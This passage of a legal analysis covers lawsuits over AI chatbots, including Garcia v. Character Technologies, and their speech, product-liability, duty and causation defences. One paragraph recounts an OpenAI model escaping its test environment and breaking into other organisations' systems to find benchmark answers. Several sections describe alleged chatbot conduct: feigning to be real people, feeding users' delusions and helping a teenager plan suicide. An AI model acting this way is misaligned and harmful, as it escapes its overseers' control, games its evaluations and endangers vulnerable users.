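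Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out its owners' expressive choice. She asked whether this would still be true if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second example, and she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it was speech.

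Conway left open whether the output is speech, which is different from holding that it is not. Garcia's lawyers blurred this distinction the same day in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), where they told readers that the outputs "are not protected speech". The company lost the chance to end the case before discovery, but it could have raised the question again once there was evidence about how the system worked.

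### The critics and the design argument

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group known as FIRE (2025), called this analysis "cursory" in a brief it submitted the following month. It argued that arranging words into an intelligible message is speech, whatever tool is used. People may disagree about whose speech it is, since developers choose the training material and adjust the model to produce the kind of output they want, and users then steer it with their requests. FIRE warned that if none of this counted as speech, the government could ban AI systems from criticising officials. The digital rights group EFF made much the same argument in a joint brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

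The critics are probably right on this point. Law professor Bambauer notes in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that Conway herself referred to "expressions within the app" when she discussed product liability. People have also sued developers for defamation over chatbot output, and a defamation claim requires a false statement.

Conway's use of Barrett's opinion is the weakest part of her reasoning. Barrett wrote only for herself, and said only that the answer "might" be different for some algorithms. As AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) points out, Barrett was also addressing a different question, whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software sorts other people's posts. Conway had already accepted that *Garcia* was about users' right to receive the output, and whether a human chose each word should matter much less for that right.

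The company's lawyers share some of the blame. FIRE acknowledges in a footnote that the defendants raised only users' rights, so Conway never heard a full argument about the choices developers make in training. Law professor Eric Goldman suggests in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the defendants avoided identifying a speaker so that they could still deny being publishers in other cases, such as defamation suits. He thinks they gave up some of their strongest arguments by doing so. He still calls Conway's doubt about whether strings of words are speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong".

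FIRE also accuses Conway of departing from decades of cases in which courts refused to hold media companies liable for the effects of their work. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal judge in Florida rejected the claim that broadcasters should have protected a boy who had allegedly become addicted to television violence and imitated it. Other courts rejected similar claims about a television film and a rap album. In April 2025, a federal judge in Illinois relied partly on the First Amendment in deciding *Angelilli v. Activision*, a case about alleged addiction to the game platform Roblox. Conway did not discuss that decision, though she was not bound by it.

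These cases are a serious obstacle for plaintiffs, but they are less similar to *Garcia* than FIRE suggests. A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme and can't know which viewer it will affect badly, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person, who may have just mentioned suicide. Its developer can program it to respond differently when that happens, so it is more reasonable to expect the developer to take precautions. The reply can still be speech, since the Supreme Court has held that interactive games are protected.

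Garcia's best answer to the critics is that her design claims don't target ideas. Bambauer rejects Conway's speech analysis but thinks limiting the product claims to design "seems correct" and avoids the First Amendment defence media companies usually raise. If so, Conway could have accepted that the output was speech and still let those claims proceed.

Goldman calls the line between design and content "illusory". He argues that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does, and that its design is itself a form of expression. In March 2026, Lyons made the objection more forcefully in another AEI commentary, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*. According to Lyons, the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, so the claim penalises content whatever label the plaintiff gives it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which few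 restrictions survive because they must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Lyons is right that the injury came through words, but what the law would require of the company also matters, and that varies by feature. Without judging any message, a jury could decide whether the app should have checked ages or offered a way to report problems. The characters' human mannerisms are harder to classify. An ellipsis that makes a character appear to be typing is part of the interface, but if a court penalised the company because a character insisted it was a real person, it would be regulating what the chatbot said.

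Goldman believed that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks online, in which case an app could hardly be defective for lacking them. Lyons is more optimistic about age-verification rules that apply regardless of content. He expects courts to review them under a more lenient test that well-designed rules have a meaningful chance of passing.

An appeals court would probably have treated the chatbot's output as speech and let a narrower case about safeguards continue. That would have hurt Garcia, whose most disturbing evidence was in the conversations, but it would not have given the company the complete immunity it wanted.

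### Duty, warnings and the dismissed claim

To win her negligence claim, Garcia also had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law doesn't ordinarily make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide. A hospital can take on that duty when it has a patient in its custody, and Garcia argued that the company's control over its app was comparable. Conway found no legal authority for that comparison.

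Conway accepted a broader argument. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers. Conway reasoned that they created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public, and that they were in a position to control that risk. This reasoning does not depend on the victim being a child or the death being a suicide, so a plaintiff could use it against a developer over other kinds of injury.

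The defence also attacked the failure-to-warn claim, arguing that Garcia had not alleged that she restricted her son's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring either. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

The deceptive practices claim survived because Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Some characters also presented themselves as therapists, but Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell thought they were licensed.

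Conway let two other claims proceed on thinner reasoning, and both would have been vulnerable later. Garcia alleged that the company broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway allowed this claim largely because neither side had properly argued whether text messages could count. She also allowed the unjust enrichment claim because she was not ready to say that access to the app was an adequate return for Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Goldman objects that courts don't normally assess whether a bargain was adequate, and that nearly every business keeps customer data and uses it to win repeat business.

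The distress claim failed because Florida's standard is unusually strict. The defendant's conduct must be outrageous, which typically requires offensive physical contact, but Sewell interacted with the characters only on a screen. The conduct must also be directed at the plaintiff, or happen in her presence if directed at her child. Garcia was suing over her own distress, and she had not known what her son was doing on the app. Conway did not allow her to rewrite the claim.

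### Google and the founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, a conversational language model, as engineers at Google. According to Garcia, they wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 it licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

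Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Conway found it sufficient that Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

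She contrasted it with a 2006 case in which a company had designed car seats with Saturn, the carmaker, but had not taken a substantial part in integrating them into the cars. Renting out processors seems even further from a chatbot's personality than designing a seat is from building a car. The claim against Google therefore depended heavily on whether it had supplied the model. Goldman worries that the same reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for products that other companies build on its models. Conway's ruling did not go that far, because Garcia had alleged a much closer relationship than an ordinary licence.

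Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. To prove this, she had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Garcia pointed to internal reports and research at Google about the dangers of its models, including the risk that people would read too much meaning into generated text. Conway thought that if Garcia's account was true, these reports and research could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

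The inference is fairly weak. Google could have known that LaMDA had problems in 2021 without knowing that a different company's app had them in 2023. As Goldman points out, Google might have believed the problems had been dealt with. Internal messages could have shown whether Google knew.

Aiding and abetting also requires substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies aided terrorists who used the same services as everyone else. Conway treated Google's cloud services differently because, according to Garcia, they were available only to sophisticated customers and tailored to Character Technologies' needs. The $2.7 billion deal adds little on this point because it came about five months after Sewell died.

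Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply. She relied on an exception for shareholders who dominate a company and misuse its separate legal identity to such an extent that it is effectively their alter ego. Her complaint never used the phrase "alter ego," but it alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, controlled it, wrote much of its model, and left behind "a shell of a company" when they returned to Google. Conway wrote that this "conceivably could support" the theory. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction, after which the founders could renew their objection.

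Conway only postponed the question of whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, but several readers have taken this for a decision against them. Tech Justice Law Project announced that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, and *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), a lawyer's webinar presentation, describes the ruling in similar terms.

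### The refused appeal and the settlement

Like any ruling on a motion to dismiss, the order left the facts undecided, including whether Google had built the model. Conway noted that discovery might disprove the allegation that Google had access to Sewell's data. She did not mention Section 230 in the order, so *Garcia* gives no guidance on whether that law protects chatbots.

Character Technologies and Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. A federal trial judge can allow this when a ruling depends on a debatable question of law and an early answer could end the case sooner. FIRE argued that the speech question was ideal for early review because the first rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades. It cited a 1997 decision on Section 230 that hundreds of courts later followed. The trade group NetChoice (2025) backed Google's request. Conway declined four such outside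 briefs, which she considered unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

The judge refused to allow an immediate appeal on 15 July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the companies won on appeal, and that the appeals court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations. Her first reason conflicts with Character Technologies' position that the First Amendment barred every claim, but it makes sense if the design claims could survive a ruling that the chatbot's output was speech.

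The case never reached a final judgment that the companies could appeal. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement included Google and both founders, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

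No appeals court reviewed Conway's treatment of speech or her distinction between design and content, and the evidence about what Google knew was never tested in open court.

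## How have courts ruled since Garcia, and which defences are undecided?

Between June 2025 and early December 2026, most of the reported rulings in chatbot cases concerned procedure. Judges decided where and when the cases would proceed, not whether the developers were liable. The main rulings, with two from neighbouring areas of law, are these:

| Date | Case | What the judge decided | Kind of ruling |
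|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | *Garcia* | Refused an immediate appeal | Procedure |
| February 2026 | ChatGPT cases, San Francisco | Put twelve suits before one judge | Procedure |
| April 2026 | Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Refused to dismiss or pause the suit because of a related state case | Procedure |
| April 2026 | *Doe v. OpenAI* | Kept a user's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs | Temporary order |
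| July 2026 | *Starbuck v. Google* | Let defamation claims over chatbot output proceed | Whether the claim is legally sufficient; facts undecided |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT cases, San Francisco | Approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | Procedure |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT users v. Microsoft | Refused to send claims to arbitration and dismissed an antitrust claim | Forum, and legal sufficiency; no injury claim |

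The Soelberg ruling decided only that the federal suit could continue alongside a state one, not whether ChatGPT caused either death. OpenAI had asked the court to stop the federal suit while the estate of Soelberg's mother sued in state court. It relied on *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to step aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Seeborg refused. According to The Answer San Diego, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. Two courts will now examine many of the same conversations and could reach different conclusions about them.

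In *Doe*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. A day after suing, she filed *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), which requested a restraining order, a hearing on a longer injunction and early access to evidence. Judge Kahn ordered the man's account to stay blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to provide his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Plaintiffs usually wait months for such evidence. But judges grant temporary orders after a quick estimate of who is likely to win and who would suffer from a delay, so the order is not a finding against OpenAI. It also put little burden on the company, which had suspended the account on 8 April.

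*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) comes closest to a ruling on a developer's responsibility for generated text. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him and produced arguments for executing him. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July, so Google must now defend text that none of its employees wrote. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she acknowledged the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law". Damage to a reputation is easier to connect to a chatbot's words than a death is, because no other person has to act on them. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a different defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong.

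The defences that matter most to injured plaintiffs are still being argued in motions and briefs. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Google has asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss *Gavalas*, the suit over a Florida man's delusions and suicide. Nearly all of these defences are at issue in the 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco.

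### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when the typical case involved a message board and a user who had posted something defamatory. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The user who wrote the post can be liable, but the board can't. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

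A chatbot developer therefore has to identify someone else who provided the text. The best candidates are the people who wrote the training data and the user who typed the request. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said a service keeps its protection when it merely supplies neutral tools for users' content. Courts have also protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages. A developer could argue that a language model is a more elaborate version of these services.

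That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page or repeats a user's own words, but much weaker when the model composes a new message to one person. Nobody who contributed to the training data wrote the reply that Sewell Setzer allegedly received before he died. The *Roommates* court also held that a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, and a model that writes the content seems to do that. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. His remark has no legal force, but the two politicians who drafted the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have taken the same view.

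Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned the design of the product and did not treat Snap as the publisher of anyone's post. In March 2025 the federal judge handling the social media addiction cases also limited platforms' protection under Section 230, according to McGuireWoods. *Lemmon* binds the federal judges in California hearing the Soelberg, *Gavalas* and school-shooting suits. The state judge in San Francisco does not have to follow it, though he may find it persuasive.

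If a developer argues under Section 230 that a chatbot's output is someone else's information, it becomes harder to argue that the First Amendment protects the output as the developer's own expression. Character Technologies avoided this conflict in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive the text. That may be the safest course for other developers too, but to use Section 230 they would still have to show that someone else provided the text. Section 230 is probably the weakest of the main defences for text that a model writes itself.

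### The First Amendment

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if a later court holds that it is, the developer could still be liable, as speakers can be for defamation and fraud. But courts have been reluctant to hold speakers liable for what listeners later do.

Tone (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for the defence in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an essay for the free-speech group FIRE. He starts with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 over errors in an advertisement. Alabama argued that the First Amendment did not apply to a dispute between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a court that orders damages for speech is using the state's power. Tone thinks the threat of damages puts more pressure on AI developers to self-censor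 than on newspapers, because a developer can't read each sentence before it goes out, as an editor can. The developer would have to close off whole subjects, including useful ones such as health and household repairs.

This is a serious drawback, and juries in individual cases are badly placed to weigh it, because they see the one user who died and not the people a franker chatbot helped. But it is much smaller for some precautions than for others. For example, a developer can stop a chatbot from playing along with a user's delusions without stopping it from discussing psychology.

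Plaintiffs can also point to cases that publishers lost. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a verdict against a magazine that had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement used to recruit a man's killers. The court allowed liability because the danger was apparent from the advertisement. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. Tone notes that free-speech advocates dispute both decisions. But *Braun* matters a good deal for the Florida State University litigation because Eleventh Circuit decisions bind federal judges in Florida.

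A chatbot that discusses one person's plan for an attack looks more like the magazine's advertisement than like an encyclopedia. But an editor could have read the advertisement before printing it, while ChatGPT produces far too much text for staff to check. Tone argues that a developer therefore has much less reason to foresee what a particular user will do. He accepts that repeated warnings to a developer would strengthen a plaintiff's case on foreseeability, but he does not accept that they would overcome the constitutional objection to creating the duty.

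The First Amendment defence is weaker when an AI system acts instead of talking. Tone gives the example of the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems to look for the answers to the benchmark it was being scored on. He says such harms fall under ordinary tort law. If even a writer for FIRE accepts this, a developer whose agent caused physical or financial damage could not count on the First Amendment to end the case.

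State consumer-protection suits also avoid part of the problem. The attorneys general mainly challenge what OpenAI told the public about its own product, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. OpenAI also cannot say that someone else provided its marketing. After the October 2026 suits but before California sued, Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts due to consider many of the same claims, so the courts may issue conflicting rulings.

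### Software as a service

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability, which applies only to products, does not cover it. If OpenAI won on this point, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and they would lose the advantage that California's risk-benefit test gives them on the burden of proof. On 1 December 2026, the San Francisco Focal still described the issue as a central legal question in the coordinated cases.

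Some of the authority for OpenAI's position is old and only loosely relevant. In the student commentary *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, citing a 1984 California decision on whether the state could tax programs delivered on punch cards. A tax dispute over programs for business customers is weak evidence of how a court should treat an app that millions of consumers use in identical form.

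Under the more recent approach, courts consider what a feature does rather than whether it is tangible. The judge in the social media cases applied such a test in her March 2025 ruling, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as an extension of the same reasoning to chatbots. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* goes further than the law has so far, because *Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on an early motion, and Conway called the app a product only for claims about its design.

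Google's argument in *Gavalas* is narrower and could succeed even if a chatbot app is a product. In its motion of 15 May 2026, Google contends that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The best precedent for this is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had wrongly identified as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Tone recounts that courts used similar reasoning to reject claims that *Dungeons & Dragons* and an Ozzy Osbourne song had led young people to suicide.

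*Winter* also contains a passage that helps the plaintiffs. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after plane crashes. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those charts from the mushroom guide, comparing the charts to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. ChatGPT looks like a faulty instrument when it calculates a medication schedule, as it allegedly did for the woman with epilepsy, but more like the book when it discusses how the Stoics regarded death.

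Plaintiffs' lawyers have adapted to this. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes complaints that increasingly focus on guardrails, default settings, marketing and procedures for escalating dangerous conversations, so that a case looks like a dispute about a defect rather than content. A similar strategy failed against Netflix. The family of a girl who died by suicide after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series depicting a teenager's suicide, accused the company of using personal data to steer vulnerable children towards it, but the judge said that "without the content, there would be no claim."

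The same is true of most chatbot suits. But Netflix's algorithm only chose which finished programme to show, whereas a judge can assess whether a chatbot's crisis safeguard worked without deciding whether a story should exist. The most likely result in San Francisco is a split similar to Conway's, in which the families can pursue strict liability over safeguards and account features but must rely on negligence, if they have a claim at all, for much of what ChatGPT wrote.

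### Terms of use and arbitration

OpenAI's terms have required most disputes with American users to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually with no public file. A developer that could enforce such terms widely would keep many of these disputes out of court and their evidence private. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration by citing terms her son had accepted at 15.

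The strength of an arbitration defence depends on who is suing. An adult user who agreed to the terms and survived, like Allan Brooks, has the weakest answer to it. A teenager can usually cancel a contract under California law. Parents who bring a wrongful-death claim are suing over their own loss, and California courts have generally refused to hold them to an arbitration agreement that only the dead person accepted. That reasoning doesn't cover a survival claim, in which the estate takes the place of the person who agreed. Shooting victims who sue never agreed to the chatbot's terms.

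A company can also lose its right to arbitrate by first litigating in court as if it had no such right, and OpenAI supported the plan to coordinate the San Francisco cases before a judge.

ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, accusing it of undermining OpenAI by requiring the company to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. In September 2026, the judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Because Microsoft did not run ChatGPT, the ruling offers little guidance on whether OpenAI could enforce its own terms against its users.

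Terms of use can also include limits on liability and bans on dangerous uses. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the case that established strict product liability in California, the state's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can't define the scope of its own responsibility for a defective product. So a ban on discussing self-harm would not excuse a defective safeguard, especially since the company builds the safeguard because it expects some users to break the ban. The terms could still help OpenAI argue that a user was partly at fault.

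### A duty to people the user attacks

The law does not ordinarily require one person to control another or to warn a potential victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

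The California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient was close enough to create a duty to other people. When therapists determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should determine it by the standards of their profession, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

Chatbot plaintiffs can compare OpenAI to a therapist. Some users confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. OpenAI can suspend accounts, and its systems look for dangerous conversations and send some to human reviewers. The company may therefore have better evidence of a threat than a therapist who has only notes and memory.

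A therapist, however, is trained to assess patients and has only a few dozen of them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction, make dark jokes or ask about crimes in the news. Even a very accurate system would flag many harmless people, and a report to the police can itself do harm. Companies could also respond to a duty by monitoring less so that they know less. *Tarasoff* partly addresses this by covering danger that a therapist should have determined, but that standard comes from an established profession, and chatbot companies have no equivalent yet.

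California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so after his release. The state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. The legislature then limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A user who talks about attacking "a school" might fall outside both rules, although a user who names the school gives the company more specific information to report.

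Florida is less favourable to this theory. One of its appeals courts declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty even for psychiatrists in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). That ruling helps OpenAI, which argues in its motion over the university shooting that it had no duty to warn and did not know of the plan, according to Law360. But a victim's widow alleges that the conversations would have alerted any reasonable person to a planned mass shooting, and that OpenAI either ignored the signs or never built the means to recognise them, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

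The two sides disagree partly about what it means for a company to know something. ChatGPT processed every message the gunman sent, but that does not mean an employee saw any of them. If only employees' knowledge counts legally, OpenAI has a strong defence unless its systems flagged the account for review. If the legal test is what a reasonable monitoring system would have detected, the parties will need evidence about how OpenAI's system worked and what it could have caught at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

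The widow's two theories also have opposite weaknesses. If she argues that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan, she can say that OpenAI created a danger, which Florida law treats as a source of duty even without a special relationship. Conway relied on that principle in *Garcia*. But the alleged help consisted of words, so the First Amendment defence applies fully. If she argues instead that OpenAI failed to alert anyone, she largely avoids the speech problem because she is complaining about conduct, but she needs a duty to warn that Florida courts have been unwilling to recognise. The first theory looks stronger under state law, and *Braun* gives her some support against the First Amendment defence.

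OpenAI had flagged and closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account before the shooting, so the families could argue that a company that takes on the task of detecting threats must do it with reasonable care. Courts sometimes impose such a duty, but usually only if the defendant's effort increased the danger or led people to rely on it. Closing the account probably did neither for people in Tumbler Ridge, who did not know the account existed. The families would have a stronger case if they could prove that staff had identified a specific threat and managers had refused to report it. The federal judge may also have to decide whether California or British Columbia law governs.

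*Doe* fits *Tarasoff* best. According to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), the user was a 53-year-old entrepreneur in a severe mental-health crisis. The alleged danger was to one identifiable woman, whom OpenAI could have warned with an ordinary message. OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April, but she alleges that its safety system had flagged him earlier, a dispute that dated internal records should resolve.

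### Statutes that change the defences

California has removed one possible defence. Under AB 316, a 2025 law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Plaintiffs must still prove their claims, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. But the law would prevent a developer from arguing that its model was an independent wrongdoer whose act broke the chain of responsibility, as a criminal's act can. That could matter more for autonomous agents than for chatbots, because agents may take steps that nobody at the company chose.

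SB 243, which took effect at the same time, creates duties instead of removing a defence. It covers "companion chatbots", systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user to take breaks. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

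This law could let a family argue that the company failed to take required steps, instead of having to make the harder argument that it owed any duty. The companies will dispute whether a general assistant is a companion chatbot, since the law excludes some systems built only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. The law came too late for most of the early suits, which concern conversations in 2025 or before, but *Habib* involves conversations in March and April 2026.

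A suit against Google may be an early test of SB 243. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a 13-year-old girl began using the company's AI Mode on a school laptop in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. They sued on 4 November 2026 under SB 243, and also brought the usual claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Google can argue that AI Mode is a search tool, so the statute doesn't cover it. The volume of her messages suggests that she was using it as something else, but the statute depends partly on what the system can do, not only on how one child used it. Because the family lives in North Carolina, the parties could also dispute whether a California law protects her.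 Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to federal court in California.

Congress has considered broader changes. A 2023 bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI expired without passing. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, let injured people sue developers under federal law, and restrict contract terms that waive their rights. *AI Product Liability*, a guide from the legal information site AI Standard of Care, notes that the bill has not passed but suggests that it could still influence how judges interpret existing law. That seems optimistic, since judges have little reason to follow a bill that isn't law. If it did pass, OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument that ChatGPT is a service, and it would lose much of the protection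 in its terms of use. The First Amendment defence would survive, because Congress can't remove a constitutional protection by statute.

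## Can plaintiffs prove that a chatbot caused a death?

A family that overcomes all of these defences still has to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Suicide usually has several causes, and the person who could have said most about them cannot testify. No judge or jury has yet decided the question of causation in the reported chatbot cases.

### General and specific causation

General causation means that something can cause a type of injury, and specific causation means that it caused a particular person's injury. In a suit over a drug, plaintiffs usually prove general causation with studies that compare people who took the drug with people who didn't. For specific causation, they rely on medical records, the timing of the injury and an expert who explains why other causes are less likely.

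Plaintiffs sometimes try to use statistics to prove both. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that their statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. If a product multiplies a risk by R, a share of (R − 1)/R of the injuries among its users would not have happened without it. When R is 1.2, that is one injury in six. Plaintiffs must prove that the product "more likely than not" caused the injury, so the share must be above one half, which happens only when R is above 2. Families with good evidence about the individual can rely on weaker statistics.

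Chatbot plaintiffs may need less scientific evidence than drug plaintiffs to prove general causation, because few people doubt that words can push someone towards suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the death of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy. Roy had stopped partway through his attempt, and the judge found that Carter told him by phone to continue. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Prosecutors had no recording of the call and relied on a message Carter later sent to a friend, which is weaker evidence of what was said than a chat log would be.

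But Carter gave a direct instruction at a moment of hesitation. Many of the chatbot complaints describe less direct influence, such as months of flattery, companionship and agreement. Whether that can cause a suicide is a scientific question that judges will probably expect experts to answer.

### "But for" and "substantial factor"

The traditional test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy drowned on an outing with another family. The jurors found the adults negligent but decided their negligence had not caused his death. The California Supreme Court thought the old instruction on causation had probably misled the jurors. It told trial judges to ask jurors whether the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

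Under California's current instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. This definition helps plaintiffs less than it seems to, because conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is when each of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and destroy a house.

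In a design claim, jurors have to consider what would have happened if the product had lacked the defect. The parents of Adam Raine have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had, for example, ended conversations about self-harm, not that he would have lived if he had never opened ChatGPT. In their failure-to-warn claim, jurors have to consider what the family would have done if OpenAI had told them of the danger. The parents can testify about that directly, though they have an obvious interest in the answer.

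A history of suicidal thoughts does not defeat a claim by itself. Defendants must generally take their victims as they find them, so a company can be liable for harming someone who was unusually vulnerable. The history still matters because it raises the likelihood that the person would have died even without the chatbot.

### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between a defendant's fault and a death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's negligence, was the proximate cause of his death.

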